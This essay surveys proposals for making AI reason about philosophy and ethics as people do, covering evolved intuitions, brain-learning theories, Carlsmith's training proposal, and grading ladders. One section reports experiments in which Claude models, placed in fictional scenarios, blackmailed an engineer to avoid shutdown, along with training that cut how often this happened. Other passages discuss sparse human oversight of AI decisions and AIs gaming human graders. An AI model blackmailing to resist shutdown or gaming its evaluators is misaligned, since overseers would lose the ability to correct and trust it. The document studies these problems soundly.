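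On this account, evolved moral intuitions rank only some outcomes. They clearly rule out killing everyone but give little guidance on subjects far from ancestral life, so many complete sets of values would fit them. Population ethics is presumably one of those subjects, and an AI would need some other basis for its judgments about it.

A bigger difficulty is that the proposal treats the moral status of AI as a question about reproduction. Every intelligent thing our ancestors met had evolved, so people easily come to treat a clever machine as a being with interests of its own. Under the proposal, this is a maladaptive mistake, like eating enough sugar to develop diabetes, and AIs should have no moral weight. An uploaded human mind would still have moral weight because it is a product of evolution. But a maladaptive choice is one that is bad for reproduction, and people who wonder whether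 an AI can suffer aren't asking what would help them reproduce. Contraception is also maladaptive, and that doesn't make using it a mistake. The proposal also gives a better reason for caution, which is that granting rights to powerful AIs could lead to human extinction. Someone who cares nothing about spreading their genes could accept that reason.

If people get much of their morality from their culture, the definition would also leave out things they care about. An AI relying on it might treat concern for distant strangers or farm animals as a misfiring instinct and try to correct it.

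### One learner and many drives

If Jacob Cannell's 2015 account of the brain is right, an AI would need to copy much less. He argued that people are born with a general learning system, a reward system, a rough brain layout and a few simple circuits, and that they learn everything else. The genome can't specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one, so it has to build a simpler system that learns.

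His main evidence comes from brain areas that took on new functions. In a study published in 2000, researchers rerouted nerves from ferrets' eyes to the area that normally processes sound. The area developed the edge detectors typical of visual areas, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people who find their way by listening for echoes process those echoes mainly in areas that sighted people use for vision.

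Readers objected that the same brain areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and even in different species. Damage to one area can also leave a specific and lasting disability, such as an inability to recognize faces. Cannell replied that an area may come to handle vision simply because it is closest to the signals from the eyes. He added that damage to a computer destroys the software on it, so damage to a brain would destroy learned abilities as well as innate ones. Both replies are reasonable, but if any area could learn any job, people born with a defect in one area should be able to use another, and often they can't fully do so. Cannell's account also doesn't easily explain why the chicks expected hidden objects to stay put after seeing thousands of them jump, unless that expectation comes from one of the few innate circuits.

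Cannell expected an AI that used learning methods similar to people's, and learned from much the same data, to end up with a similar mind. If he is right, builders don't need to copy any special way of reasoning. But two learners with the same methods and data would still learn to want different things if they found different things rewarding.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, focuses on those rewards in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). Byrnes agrees that the cortex and several other regions mostly learn, but expects the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are older and deeper, to contain many small components that the genome specifies, such as a group of cells that control hunger. These components produce what Byrnes calls innate drives, which include avoiding pain and liking sweet things.

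On this view, builders would need to copy only the drives. Byrnes and Cannell agree that describing them fully might take thousands of lines of code. Byrnes attributes evolved purposes to what people find rewarding, whereas the 2013 comment attributed them to people's reasoning. Byrnes's account fits the evidence on jealousy and kinship better.

But nobody has written that code, and Byrnes and Cannell disagree about what would be in it. Byrnes thinks people are born with a drive for status. Cannell thinks children learn to want status because they soon discover how much depends on what their parents think, and because they have a general drive to gain control and keep their options open. If Cannell is right, an AI with curiosity and that general drive could acquire many human social motives by growing up among people. If Byrnes is right, the same AI would lack some of those motives and might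 not see why humiliation is bad.

The drives are also crude. An apparently innate face detector seems to respond to any three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Cannell plausibly suggests that such a signal could still lead to a mature human value. The crude detector tends to fire at the same moments as the more accurate concept the child is learning, so the brain can use the match to connect the drive to the concept. People's values would then depend on their experience as well as their drives, and an AI with human drives but no human childhood might connect those drives to the wrong things. If people also have specialized ways of reasoning, an AI that copied only the drives could share our aims and still reach different conclusions.

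### Extending concepts as people do

Carlsmith would train an AI on good philosophical reasoning instead of copying the mechanisms that produce it in people. People learn words such as "knowledge" and "honest" from ordinary cases, and philosophers work out how to apply them to strange ones. An AI has the same problem, which engineers call out-of-distribution generalization, whenever a situation is unlike its training examples. For Carlsmith, teaching an AI to extend concepts as people would is like raising someone in a culture, whereas all rational beings might work out mathematics in the same way.

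This approach assumes, as the 2013 comment does, that human philosophy depends partly on human psychology, but it also assumes that another kind of mind can learn the results from examples.

Carlsmith worries more about whether an AI will be disposed to do human-like philosophy than about whether it will be able to, since it may also understand other ways of doing philosophy. Ethics may be especially difficult because moral philosophers, unlike forecasters, never find out whether they were right, only whether others come to agree with them.

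An AI's philosophical judgment doesn't have to match human judgment perfectly. Carlsmith imagines an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, "schmonesty", which it extends to new cases using a slightly inhuman "schmilosophy". This AI could still be honest in all the cases that matter. People get many philosophical questions wrong without disaster, and recognizing that an AI shouldn't kill everyone doesn't require sophisticated philosophy.

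Carlsmith's main example of a concept that needs a closer match is manipulation. Brainwashing obviously counts, but it is less clear whether emotional rhetoric does. A superintelligence could predict people's reactions far better than parents can predict their children's, so it would constantly face choices about how to influence them, sometimes with no time to ask for guidance. People could wait for better advisers before deciding how to settle space, but they would have to address manipulation sooner, because they would already be talking to the AIs that were helping them get those advisers.

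To teach such concepts, Carlsmith suggests collecting examples of people reasoning well about real decisions, which academic papers seldom contain. Excellent philosophers would grade the AI's reasoning, with help from other AIs when they couldn't judge it alone. Researchers would also develop ways to inspect how the AI reached its conclusions.

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Dai raised several objections:

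- Human examples and grades are slow and expensive to produce, and there is no trustworthy standard behind them.
- Human grades may stop being reliable when a superhuman AI is trying hard to get good ones.
- Methods for using AIs to help people grade have been underwhelming, and philosophy may be unusually hard for them.
- An AI could look competent while lacking some important part of how people do philosophy.
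- Philosophers disagree so much that much of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone or reproduce the whole range of views, and neither seems acceptable.

Dai worried that AIs might overtake people in most areas while their philosophy stayed poor or distorted, and that by then it would be too late to stop. Dai could see only one way to avoid this, which was for the AIs to recognize that they were bad at philosophy and what that implied. The worry is plausible because current models can prove famous conjectures but are barely better than chance at choosing between research proposals. In an interview for Forethought, Dai and Fin Moorhouse discuss whether such a gap is inevitable.

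The objection about disagreement is hard to avoid. Carlsmith treats whose philosophy an AI should learn as part of the wider question of whom it should serve, and leaves both open. That is reasonable in an essay about method, but it means "human-like" doesn't yet describe a single target. The method is disputed too, and another commenter warned against making reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy because some philosophers reject it.

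### Whether training carries over to new cases

Carlsmith's approach works only if an AI applies what it learns to cases unlike its training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this with fictional scenarios in which Anthropic's model Claude could do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each version misbehaved. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

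| What the examples showed | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | None | 22% |
| An AI resisting a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behavior helped only a little unless they also included good reasons for it. The advice was the least like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. Yet it worked as well as the best of the other sets with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader check for misconduct. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate rose to 19 percent when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution,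 Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

This is encouraging for philosophy, because a philosopher's reasons matter at least as much as the verdict. But nearly everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, so the experiments can't show whether a model would agree with people about what counts as manipulation in harder cases.

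In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about their intended values before the usual training on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were given first. Developers could use this to steer how a model generalizes. The result also illustrates the "grue" problem, since the examples fit both sets of values and something else has to determine which one the model learns.

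Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic about training at Anthropic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This makes it harder to judge an AI by how it reasons, as Carlsmith hopes to do, unless researchers learn to read its internal activity, which Lindsey's team is trying to do.

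Training an AI on examples of human judgment could fail without anyone noticing if that judgment depends on something the AI can't learn from examples. The AI might even give the same reasons as people until it met a case nobody had thought to test.

### Leaving the judgment to people

A participant in the 2013 thread suggested an AI that relies on emulated philosophers. Such an AI wouldn't need to learn their judgment. It would have a reason to protect the emulations from the start, because its goal would be whatever they concluded and it would need them to find out what that was. Its builders could test it first by replacing the emulations with simpler programs and checking that it acted on the results. The emulations could work out for themselves how to organize their society, although their values might drift over a long period.

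A faithful brain emulation would include every evolved mechanism, so nobody would need a theory of them. If the emulation were imperfect, it would matter which theory was right. If Byrnes's account is correct, an emulation with an accurate cortex and a simplified hypothalamus might reason as well as the original person but care about different things.

Consulting living people is more practical, but it requires an AI to serve people whose philosophy it may not share. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* makes this point with a thought experiment about serving a superintelligent alien. Dai was debating Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had proposed designs of this kind. Christiano thought a human servant could do well without understanding much of the alien's philosophy, by following a simple policy of acquiring resources, avoiding anything the alien would find terrible, and keeping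 the alien safe and in control.

Dai worried that a servant cleverer than the alien would trust its own mistaken model of the alien's wishes. Christiano replied that a slightly less capable version of the servant could usually foresee such a mistake and warn the alien. Dai also pointed out that acquiring resources raises many philosophical questions, such as how much risk to take with new technology and how much animal suffering matters. The servant could ask about these, but the alien might not know the answers either.

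Christiano and Dai also disagreed about how much extra work caution would take. This mattered because people who asked their AIs to explain less might get ahead of those who asked for more. Christiano thought a careful overseer could get by with checking very few decisions. If it checked one in 10,000, each check could take 100 times as much work as carrying out the decision and still add only 1 percent to the average work per decision. Dai answered that the AI would still have to predict the overseer's verdict on the unchecked decisions, which could take a lot of work.

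Christiano guessed that an AI choosing among today's policies would need to ask him only a dozen or so questions to achieve more than 99 percent of what he valued. That might be true of ordinary decisions. But the answer to one question about population ethics could determine how an AI used most of its resources, and philosophers have not agreed on that answer.

This approach assumes that an AI can predict human judgments without having the mechanisms that produce them. If it can't, it can ask people more often, which works until the questions become too complicated for them to answer.

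### Aiming at the truth

Carl Shulman proposes testing several superintelligences on checkable questions and using the results to choose among them. This plan doesn't require an AI to resemble people. As Adelstein describes it for Forethought, the candidates would have different policies for forming beliefs. They might differ in how they weigh intuitions about particular cases against general principles, or the simplicity of a theory against its fit to the data. The tests could cover mathematics, science and forecasting.

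Adelstein acknowledges that the methods that do best on these tests may not be the best ones for philosophy. Success in science may depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, whereas success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. The tests could then favor an AI that gives moral intuitions almost no weight and accepts the repugnant conclusion because the total view, which implies it, is so simple. Adelstein hopes that a superintelligence would start with better intuitions than ours, since it might not share biases such as our trouble imagining large numbers.

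The tests might also fail to produce a meaningful winner. Two AIs that differed only in how far they trusted moral intuitions could make the same predictions in physics, so no result there would favor either. Adelstein suggests combining the views of the best performers, which would reduce the effect of any one AI's quirks but not of a mistake they all shared.

Shulman's plan makes most sense if evolved mechanisms distort people's view of the truth, or if whatever is good about those mechanisms also helps with questions whose answers can be checked. If the mechanisms instead give people a grasp of moral truth that is useless in science, the tests could fail to select an AI that had something similar.

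Adelstein also describes a ladder of evaluators, which starts with human judgment and tries to improve on it. Recognizing that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher is easier than writing philosophy as well as he did. Human philosophers could therefore train AIs to reason somewhat better than they do by grading the quality of the AIs' reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. Developers could run several ladders and trust the answers on which the ladders converged.

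The ladders might never converge, because an ideal Kantian may reason just as well as an ideal utilitarian. An AI might also, at some point, become unable to recognize work better than its own. In a conversation with Adelstein for Forethought, Moorhouse doubts that AIs can evaluate one another well enough for the plan to work. Results from current models give his doubt some support. The model that leads the Conceptual Reasoning Index did little better than chance at comparing safety proposals, so a model that grades one kind of reasoning well can still grade another poorly.

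Humans grade only the first generation of AIs in the ladder. If human judgment depends on a mechanism that AIs lack, that generation might learn to produce the kinds of answers human graders usually approve of without learning why they approve of them. It would then grade the next generation's answers by their outward features. Separate ladders that started with similar human graders could all end up with the same error, so agreement between them wouldn't show that their answers were true.
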